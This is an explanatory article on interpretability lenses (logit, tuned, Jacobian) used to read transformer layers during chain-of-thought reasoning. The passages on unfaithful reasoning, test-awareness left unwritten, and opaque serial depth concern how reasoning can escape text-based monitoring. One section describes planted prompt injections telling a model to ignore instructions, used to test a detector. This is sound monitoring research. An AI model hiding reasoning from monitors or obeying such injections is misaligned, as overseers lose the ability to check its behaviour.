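# Layer-by-layer inspection of chain-of-thought reasoning in language models for safety analysis

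## Layers, tokens and written reasoning

Layer-by-layer inspection of chain-of-thought reasoning means reading a language model's internal numbers while the model works through a problem in writing. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. AI developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch unsafe behaviour early. But the text comes from a much larger calculation, which can contain information that the text leaves out. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have built tools that turn some of the internal numbers into words or probabilities. Safety researchers use these tools to check, for example, whether a model internally represents a request as harmful.

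Almost all of this work concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tool's results depend on which part of the transformer it measures.

### One token from input to output

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What should I never mix with bleach?" Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector here is a list of numbers, hundreds in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at a token position that each layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel. The layers pass information to one another through it, and it does no processing itself.

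A layer is one of the successive processing stages that every token passes through, and it has two parts. The first part, the attention heads, moves information between positions. Each head takes information from the residual streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream at the current token, so the vector at "bleach" can also reflect "never" and "mix". The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), MLPs often retrieve stored facts. In the bleach example, one such fact would be that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas.

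If h is the residual stream and ℓ the number of the layer, the survey's equation for one layer is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention heads have added their output. Every layer only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. Information therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

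The unembedding matrix turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores at the final position to probabilities and picks a token. In a chatbot, the software adds control tokens after the user's words, ending with a marker that opens the model's turn. The first word of the reply, perhaps "Ammonia", therefore comes from the stream at that marker, not at the question mark.

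An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one token position. Nobody can read it directly. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the residual stream's space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so no single number in the vector need mean anything. Neuron outputs also have to share dimensions, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Interpreting an activation therefore requires a readout, which is any procedure that turns it into something a person can understand. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to a middle layer as if it were the last.

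### Depth and sequence

After the model produces "Ammonia", the software appends that token to the text and runs the layers again to get the next one. The computation therefore extends along two axes, depth and sequence. Depth is the number of layers used to produce each token, which is fixed in an ordinary transformer. GPT-3, for example, had 96 layers regardless of the question. Sequence is the text, which grows by one token per pass, and each new token becomes an input to all later passes.

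A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method as fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning, which often rewards answers that a program can check. The survey also reports that reasoning models use about as much depth as the base models they come from. The improvement comes from longer text rather than deeper computation for each token.

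Writing helps because information within the transformer can travel only up, from one layer to the next, or right, from one position to a later one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build on this restriction in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, noting that an early layer can use a late layer's intermediate result only if the result passes through a written token. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between one interpretable point, such as a token, and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding n numbers in pairs takes only about log₂ n steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest version they examined and 11,662 for the largest.

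Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 50 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 50 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,100 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 50. Writing a token restarts the count, so a thousand tokens of reasoning give the model up to a thousand such chains of steps, one after another, with readable text in between. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and little growth in depth over recent years. Developers have added serial computation mostly by having models write more.

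These figures are an upper limit on how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, but they don't estimate how much it actually does. A few thousand steps is plenty for a question about bleach, which a model can answer without any chain of thought.

Depth need not be fixed. In a looped transformer, a block of layers runs several times on its own output before the model produces a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI had used this design in part of its Astra model, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation at less than twice that of GPT-4, but Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models is possible. Other experimental designs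 go further and feed vectors back into the model in place of tokens, which multiplies the depth by the number of unwritten steps.

### The grid

The two axes form a grid with a column for each token position, a row for each layer and one activation in each cell. The table shows a toy model with four layers. X marks the activation at layer 2 of the third token. In this example, the model itself wrote tokens 4 and 5.

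| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | no link | no link | X reaches it | X reaches it | X reaches it |
| Layer 3 | no link | no link | X reaches it | X reaches it | X reaches it |
| Layer 2 | no link | no link | **X** | only through text | only through text |
| Layer 1 | feeds X | feeds X | feeds X | only through text | only through text |

The four cells at the lower right are the bottleneck that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe. X can affect them only by changing which token the model writes. X can affect the cells above them directly, through attention, and the information it passes this way does not have to appear in the text.

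If a model with 96 layers, such as GPT-3, writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, the grid has 96,000 cells, one for each layer at each token position, and each cell holds thousands of numbers. Some studies read one layer at every position, and others read every layer at one position. A result from one cell may not hold for neighbouring cells.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes a grid of layers and tokens that shows the top-ranked word in each cell while Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows an instruction to count to five and introspect deeply. The model writes only the count, but the readout in the middle layers also shows "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The readout is mostly noise in roughly the lowest third of the layers, and in the last few it switches to the token the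 model is about to write.

The layers in a column run in order from bottom to top, but they all belong to a single pass that produces a single token. Suppose a readout of the bleach question shows "poison" at layer 20 and "ammonia" at layer 60, both at the marker that opens the reply. These are stages in computing one word, so it would be wrong to report that the model considered poison first and then moved on. A concept that disappears near the top of a column has not necessarily been discarded, because the last layers are largely taken up with the next token and attention may already have made the concept available to later positions. Following reasoning over time requires comparing columns, and even that works only for text the model has written itself, because the hardware usually processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

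### Four meanings of "unsafe content"

A report that someone found unsafe content inside a model can mean at least four things, and the bleach question separates them.

The weakest claim is that the model represents a harmful topic, for example that some activation carries information about toxic gas. The model should represent that information here, because a correct answer to this question depends on it. A detector that reacted to the topic alone would also flag every safety leaflet about toxic gas.

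A stronger claim is that the model recognises harm, meaning that its activations distinguish requests that could cause damage from those that could not. The person asking about bleach wants to avoid an accident, so a model that handles the question well would represent the gas without marking the request as harmful.

The model may also have a disposition to comply, meaning that its activations favour answering over refusing before it writes the first word of its reply. In this case the model should answer, but it might refuse even if its activations group the question with harmless ones.

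A model may write harmful text, meaning text that would help someone do damage. Naming a danger doesn't by itself make text harmful. For example, "Never mix bleach with ammonia" names a dangerous pair of chemicals, but it is a warning. A reasoning model's chain of thought and final answer must be judged separately, because the chain of thought may contain harmful text that the answer leaves out.

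There is good evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from their disposition to comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two token positions in cases where the two should diverge, namely harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few control tokens later, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

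The split also appears across layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of one multilingual model, reports that the model detects harm in its middle layers, while the change in activations that accompanies refusal is largest in the late ones. The directions for harm detection and refusal are nearly unrelated. Their cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested the separation by intervention, changing an activation during a run to see whether behaviour depends on it. In the open model OLMo-3, removing one direction cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but barely changed the model's score on moral judgments, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. It is less clear how far this generalises, because refusal appeared to draw on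 moral content more broadly in a Llama model that Reblitz-Richardson also examined.

### When the text and the computation differ

A chain of thought is faithful if its stated steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. In the opposite case, as Hu and colleagues describe it, the internal computation and the written reasoning diverge. For example, a model might write about five household cleaners and then name ammonia, even though its activations had already fixed that answer before the list began. Every sentence in such a chain could be true. The text could even be useful, since each written token feeds into later forward passes whether or not it accurately describes the earlier ones. Faithfulness is therefore different from correctness, and readers often cannot check faithfulness from the text alone.

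The main reason to inspect a model's layers is that it can represent internally that a request is harmful, or that a scenario looks like a test, without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In some experiments, readouts from the layers have detected this kind of unwritten content.

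## Decoding middle layers with the output vocabulary

The logit lens reads a middle layer with the model's own unembedding matrix. For an activation h, the readout is:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The norm step rescales h the way the model rescales its final vector, and softmax converts the token scores, or logits, to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens for one layer and one position. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches the method to non-experts, describes it as asking what the model would predict if it had to commit at this layer.

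The logit lens formula leaves out what the later layers add to h. The final vector equals h plus the sum of those additions, and the formula sets that sum to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

### First results in GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The post examined a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Decoding the earliest layers often produced nonsense. In somewhat deeper layers, the top-ranked token tended to be a shallow guess, such as a word of the right part of speech, and the guesses then improved. The readout was often close to the model's final output long before the last layer.

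One test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", some layers ranked "million" first, but the model's final prediction was a comma, whereas the real text continued with "billion". After "an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive".

Some answers appeared only in late layers. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later ended with "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the information somewhere to copy the word, but in a form that the lens could not show.

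Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the logit lens should work. Layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so they can easily leave a direction unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work on a given model. A model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish.

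### Mismatched coordinates

A toy model shows how this can mislead a safety analyst. Its vocabulary has two tokens, "sorry" and "sure", and every vector has two numbers. The unembedding row for "sorry" is (1, 0) and the row for "sure" is (0, 1). Without normalisation, the score for "sorry" is the first number in the vector and the score for "sure" is the second.

At a middle layer, the state is (0.2, 2.0). The logit lens gives "sure" a probability of e^2.0 / (e^0.2 + e^2.0), or about 86%. The later layers add (1.8, −2.2), so the final state is (2.0, −0.2) and the model outputs "sorry" with a probability of about 90%.

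An analyst who concludes that the model was about to comply and then switched to refusing is assuming that all layers share coordinates. But the later layers may rotate every state by 90 degrees, taking (x, y) to (y, −x). The second number at this middle layer would then stand for "sorry" on every prompt, and the model would never have favoured "sure". A single prompt can't distinguish these two cases, but many prompts can, because a fixed rotation would appear on all of them and a real switch only on some.

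Belrose and colleagues found this kind of failure in real models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the average probabilities from the lens with those from the model's final output. The difference was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

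They traced the problem partly to a few dimensions with very large values, which appear at some layers and not others. Even after they removed these dimensions, the activation statistics drifted steadily from layer to layer and often changed sharply at the last one.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy was to translate each layer's activations before applying the unembedding:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

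Here A is a matrix and b is a vector, and each layer has its own A and b. In the toy model, A would be the 90-degree rotation and b would be zero. The lens would turn (0.2, 2.0) into (2.0, −0.2) and give "sorry" a probability of 90%, matching the model's output.

Belrose and colleagues found A and b by running ordinary text through the unchanged model and adjusting the two to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. Because they matched the lens to the model's own output rather than to the correct next word, training did not reward the lens for learning things that the model had not. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

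The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two in a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often each lens ranked the correct next token first.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
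| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The two meet at the last layer because there is nothing left to translate.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in one layer of Pythia 410M that most affected the lens, erased each one during a run, and measured the change in the model's output. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

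"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested one safety application, detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to hijack it. The researchers added a message to multiple-choice questions telling Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer, then looked for unusual patterns in the tuned lens's readouts across layers. The best detector using these readouts reached an AUROC of 100% on five of nine tasks. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing. A simpler detector, which measured how unusual a single middle-layer activation was, also reached 100% on those five tasks. It beat the lens on two of the other tasks and lost on one. Translating activations into words therefore added little to detection in this test.

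The training target also has a drawback, because A can include anything the later layers do consistently, whether it is a harmless change of coordinates or a real step of reasoning. If the rotation in the toy model were the step that produces the refusal, the tuned lens would show "sorry" before that step had happened.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes the problem in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When an activation represents basketball, a lens fitted in this way shows what the model will probably represent at the final layer, which can include related concepts that later layers have yet to compute. Barez and colleagues also note evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. This is a drawback for anyone looking for unspoken reasoning, because they want to see those steps. The Jacobian lens addresses the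 coordinate problem differently, by using the average effect of small changes in the activation on the model's outputs.

### Noise and common words in early layers

Even a well-trained lens may reveal little in the first few layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models as the models continued Wikipedia snippets. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in the language more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the final layer. Later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early top-ranked tokens. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them using context.

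The plain logit lens gives the opposite result on the same models, with mostly rare tokens in its early readouts. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing at that depth, since most of the vocabulary is rare and a nearly meaningless ranking will usually have a rare token on top. The same activation could therefore decode to "the" or to an obscure name, depending on the lens.

The common words may come from the tuned lens rather than the activations, because the lens's training objective gives frequent tokens more influence. Gupta and colleagues retrained a lens after cutting the influence of "the" by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers, which counts against a simple training bias, although the test covered only one token. A lens trained to match the final output would also tend to predict common words whenever an activation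 held little information about the next token. On either explanation, an analyst can learn almost nothing about what the model is working on from seeing "the" at layer 1.

The evidence for readouts from the middle of the model is better. When Pythia-6.9B answered multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the valid options rising to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model choosing among them in the second half. To test this, Gupta and colleagues copied an activation from a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one.

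The switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated, and the same held for two of the other models. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late because it ranked "neutral", which was not an option, among the top choices in the middle layers.

### Concepts without a one-token name

Both lenses can only rank single tokens, and many concepts need more than one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on completing a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to reach it the model should first identify the object as a black hole. At layer 24, a token-level readout ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would get the same vector.

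The same problem occurs with numbers. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into single digits, so a model may well represent twenty-two as one concept that has no token. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) worked around this by using the first non-zero number token to represent the whole number.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used a similar shortcut to test whether models use an intermediate fact that their chain of thought leaves out. For example, the intermediate fact in "the capital of the country that makes champagne" is France. The study applied the tuned lens at every layer, at one position in the question and one in the first written step. It counted the fact as present if the fact's first token ranked in the top 100 at any layer in either position.

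Searching every layer is useful because the study found that the signal peaks at different depths for different questions and models, but it also makes false positives more likely. With 30 layers, two positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token ranked independently at random each time would reach the top 100 at least once in about 6% of cases. Several names can also share a first token, such as "New".

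Gong and colleagues built a more direct solution called Concept Lens. It takes top-ranked tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them into phrases. It then derives a vector for each phrase and compares it with the original activation. They tested it in five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,400 sentences that each had an unstated multi-token concept. On average, it ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of sentences when built on the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% when built on the R-lens, another token-level method. An earlier method that relies on a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%.

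Most failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the list, it ranked in the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases, depending on the model and method. This limitation matters for auditors because the candidate list may omit the concepts they don't expect.

A lens can miss a property even when the property's name is a single token. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models on simple tasks such as naming a word's first letter. In an instruction-tuned Gemma model, the logit lens ranked the correct letter in the top ten for at most 8% of words at any layer. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property from activations, did so for 91% of words not seen in training. The same kind of probe trained on shuffled answers reached only 35%, so most of the first probe's success reflected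 real information in the activations.

Nadaf also found that in 10 of 72 cases, adding a vector to a model's activations made it perform a task even though the logit lens did not show the answer at any layer. The vector was the difference between average activations with and without worked examples of the task. In the most striking case, Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital city 88% of the time with the added vector, while the answer was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts.

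This comparison is weaker than it looks. The lens was applied to runs without the added vector, and in those runs the model may not have been about to name the capital. The scoring also differed, because the model's answer could appear anywhere in its next five tokens, while the lens's output was checked at only one position. Nadaf repeated the test with a restricted tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. That version could rescale and shift each number in a vector but not mix them, so it couldn't have undone the rotation in the toy model. A full tuned lens might have done better.

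### Words that later layers overwrite

A readout can also be correct for its layer but predict the output poorly. In the toy model, the middle state may have favoured "sure" before later layers reversed this on that prompt. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly midway, and that information the model relies on may never rank highly.

In a workshop with philosophy students, one participant looking for gender stereotypes typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" into a Llama model. "Steward" ranked highly at several layers, but the top prediction at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was rightly unsure how to draw firm conclusions from this, because the word's appearance doesn't establish that the model considered "steward" as an answer, or that the association would affect other outputs. Sometimes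 a word decoded from a middle layer reflects only a general tendency of the model. In the sentiment task that Gupta and colleagues studied, for example, the readout for Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied overwriting with a letter-counting task. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", whose correct answer is 3. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 prompts with answers of 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was generally close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", while LLaMA3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

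Yet the right count was present inside the models. At the last token of the word, probes recovered it with over 80% accuracy at most layers, including when the model went on to answer wrongly. Some of this information was lost by the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy there stayed below 80%.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right one, and found that the last layers widened it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP shifted about 4 percentage points of probability away from the right answer. The final layer's attention heads shifted another 9 points, and its MLP another 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the final MLP accounted for nearly all of the effect, shifting about 7.5 points.

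The lens results alone would not prove that the right answer was ahead at first and then fell behind. The gap between the two answers grows if the wrong one gains probability, even when the right one loses none. Datta and colleagues also measured this gap on about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly, so the wrong answer was bound to be ahead by the end.

An intervention gave some independent support. Datta and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed in the word or the letter, and copied activations from a run in which the model favoured the right answer into a run on the altered prompt. Copying the activations of one attention head in Qwen's final layer made the right answer less likely instead of more. The drop was about 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

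The pattern also held in instruction-tuned versions and in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, all the prompts were about English words and required an immediate answer, so the study does not show how often late layers overwrite a correct result when a model can reason in writing first.

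## The Jacobian lens and free-text descriptions of activations

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies an activation by a matrix before applying the unembedding. The matrix comes from measuring how small changes in an activation affect the model's final layer, not from training the lens to match the model's predictions.

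### From a small push to a list of words

If one number in the activation at layer ℓ and token position t increases slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at the same position. Through attention, it can also alter the final-layer vectors at later positions. If the increase is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the ratio of effect to increase for each pairing of a number in the activation with a number in the final-layer vector.

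In the toy model whose later layers rotate (x, y) to (y, −x), raising the activation's second number by 0.01 raises the final vector's first number by 0.01, so the Jacobian entry linking them is 1. Raising the activation's first number by 0.01 lowers the final vector's second number by 0.01, so that entry is −1. The other two entries are 0. Multiplying the middle state (0.2, 2.0) by this matrix gives (2.0, −0.2), and the readout then gives "sorry" a probability of 90%, as the model does.

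In a real model, the Jacobian differs from one prompt and position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's original training data. This gives one square matrix for each layer. The readout for an activation h at that layer is:

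softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that a change at a middle layer reaches the end of the model unaltered. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

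Once J has been calculated, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication. Calculating J takes much longer because it requires a backward pass, which traces effects back through the network, for every number in the vector and every prompt. For ten prompts and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is 40,960 backward passes. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper publicly at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he considers this much computation feasible even for the largest models.

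### Why the lens uses an average

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to name a concept and its use of the concept on that prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Answer A if this gas is harmless and B if it is toxic". Moving the activation towards the concept of toxicity would raise the score for "B", so the Jacobian would link toxicity to that letter. Averaging over many texts weakens this link because most of them do not contain it. It preserves the tendency to write "toxic" when the concept is active because that tendency appears in many texts.

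Gurnee and colleagues call the representations that survive averaging "verbalizable", meaning that the model could put them into words, whether or not it does. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call averaging "the conceptual heart of the method".

The average can be estimated from little data. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from ten prompts outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more prompts improved it modestly. One likely reason is that even one prompt supplies a large sample, since a sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one.

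A plain average may still include a lot of clutter. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and concluded that it mainly captures a sparse set of concepts tied to the model's near-term output. They report that a modified lens based on this analysis was considerably better at recovering the correct intermediate concepts.

### Why a trained predictor skips ahead

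A second toy model shows why the tuned lens can display an answer too early. Its later layers run a safety check instead of a rotation. The check adds 3 to the first number, the score for "sorry", whenever the second number exceeds 1. The middle state (0.2, 2.0) becomes (3.2, 2.0), and the model outputs "sorry" with a probability of 77%.

A tiny change to the middle state does not affect whether the check is triggered, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens gives "sure" a probability of 86%, which correctly describes the state before the check. If the second number is always 0 or 2 in the tuned lens's training text, that lens can match the model's output perfectly by adding 1.5 times the second number to the first. The tuned lens then gives "sorry" a probability of 77% at a layer where the check has not yet run.

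Nanda explains the difference similarly. An infinitesimal push is too small to trigger the further processing that a strongly active concept would, so the Jacobian mostly leaves that processing out. But real networks rarely have thresholds as clean as the toy model's, and an averaged Jacobian can still pick up some of what later layers compute.

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their prompts required the model to identify Mars, which the prompt did not name, before answering "red". The table summarises the results and numbers layers as percentages of the model's depth.

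| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step before the unembedding | none | matrix and added vector, trained to match the final output | average Jacobian |
| Readout on the Mars prompt | fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" | "red" from layer 38 onward | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Finding unstated intermediate concepts | second | worst | best |
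| Predicting the model's next token | second through most of the model | best | worst through most of the model |

The third row comes from six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens counted as finding the concept if the concept ranked among its top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and word associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts. At the positions tested in those prompts, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show the concept.

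Gurnee and colleagues see the Jacobian lens's poor next-token predictions as an advantage, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal how the model computes it. They also found that swapping concepts along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's answers more often than swapping them along the other lenses' directions. But they concede that the logit lens captures much of the same content in later layers and is very useful in practice.

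The comparison may also help explain why tuned lenses show common words in early layers. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the tuned lens's added vector. That vector is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's advantage there did not come from the activation. If tuned lenses for other models behave the same way, a readout of "the" at the first layer comes mostly from the lens.

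*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, shows the same contrast between the logit and Jacobian lenses in a small example on an open model, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, then showed body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

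### Three bands of depth

The lens is more useful at some layers than at others. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The readout at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly", went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven" as depth increased. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of text to copy.

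They divide the model into three bands based on many such readouts. In the noisy first third or so of the layers, the top word almost never matches the model's next token and changes from one position to the next. At about 38% of the depth, the scores start to concentrate on a few words, and the top word often stays the same across neighbouring positions. This interpretable band ends at about 92%. In the remaining layers, the top word changes more often between positions and increasingly matches the next token.

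All these measurements rely on the lens, so the lower boundary could reflect a fault in the lens rather than a change in the model. To check, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and inserted the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They then measured, without the lens, how close each activation was to the activations for each country alone. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's, which suggests that something in Claude does change at that depth.

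The early layers may still contain readable concepts in a form that the lens cannot decode. The test does not rule this out, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. The R-lens provides some evidence that they do. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, the R-lens uses the same averaging as the Jacobian lens but a modified backward pass. Its developers report clearer readouts in early layers, which suggests that the Jacobian lens causes at least some of the noise.

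The upper boundary is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues call their judgment "somewhat post-hoc", and next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band too. They also found that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that reading only 25 layers made them look sharper than they are. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a critic of the paper, argues that open models show no clear division into three bands when analysed with Anthropic's released code. Anyone applying the lens to a new model should therefore locate its readable layers instead of assuming that they run from 38% to 92%.

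### Later tokens and the GPT-2 replication

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers and counts effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Gurnee and colleagues emphasise the coordinate correction. In his review, Nanda attributes most of the measured gain to including later tokens, because versions of the lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

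His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves the fact that Jordan played basketball, before any mention of a sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point but a plausible later one, so a lens that includes later tokens is more likely to show it.

The two explanations are compatible. The tests counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, and intermediate concepts often persist into late layers, where the logit lens works well. A coordinate correction that helped only at earlier layers would therefore have raised the scores only slightly. Nanda notes that Gurnee and colleagues found the current-position version better than the logit lens at earlier layers when they compared readouts by eye.

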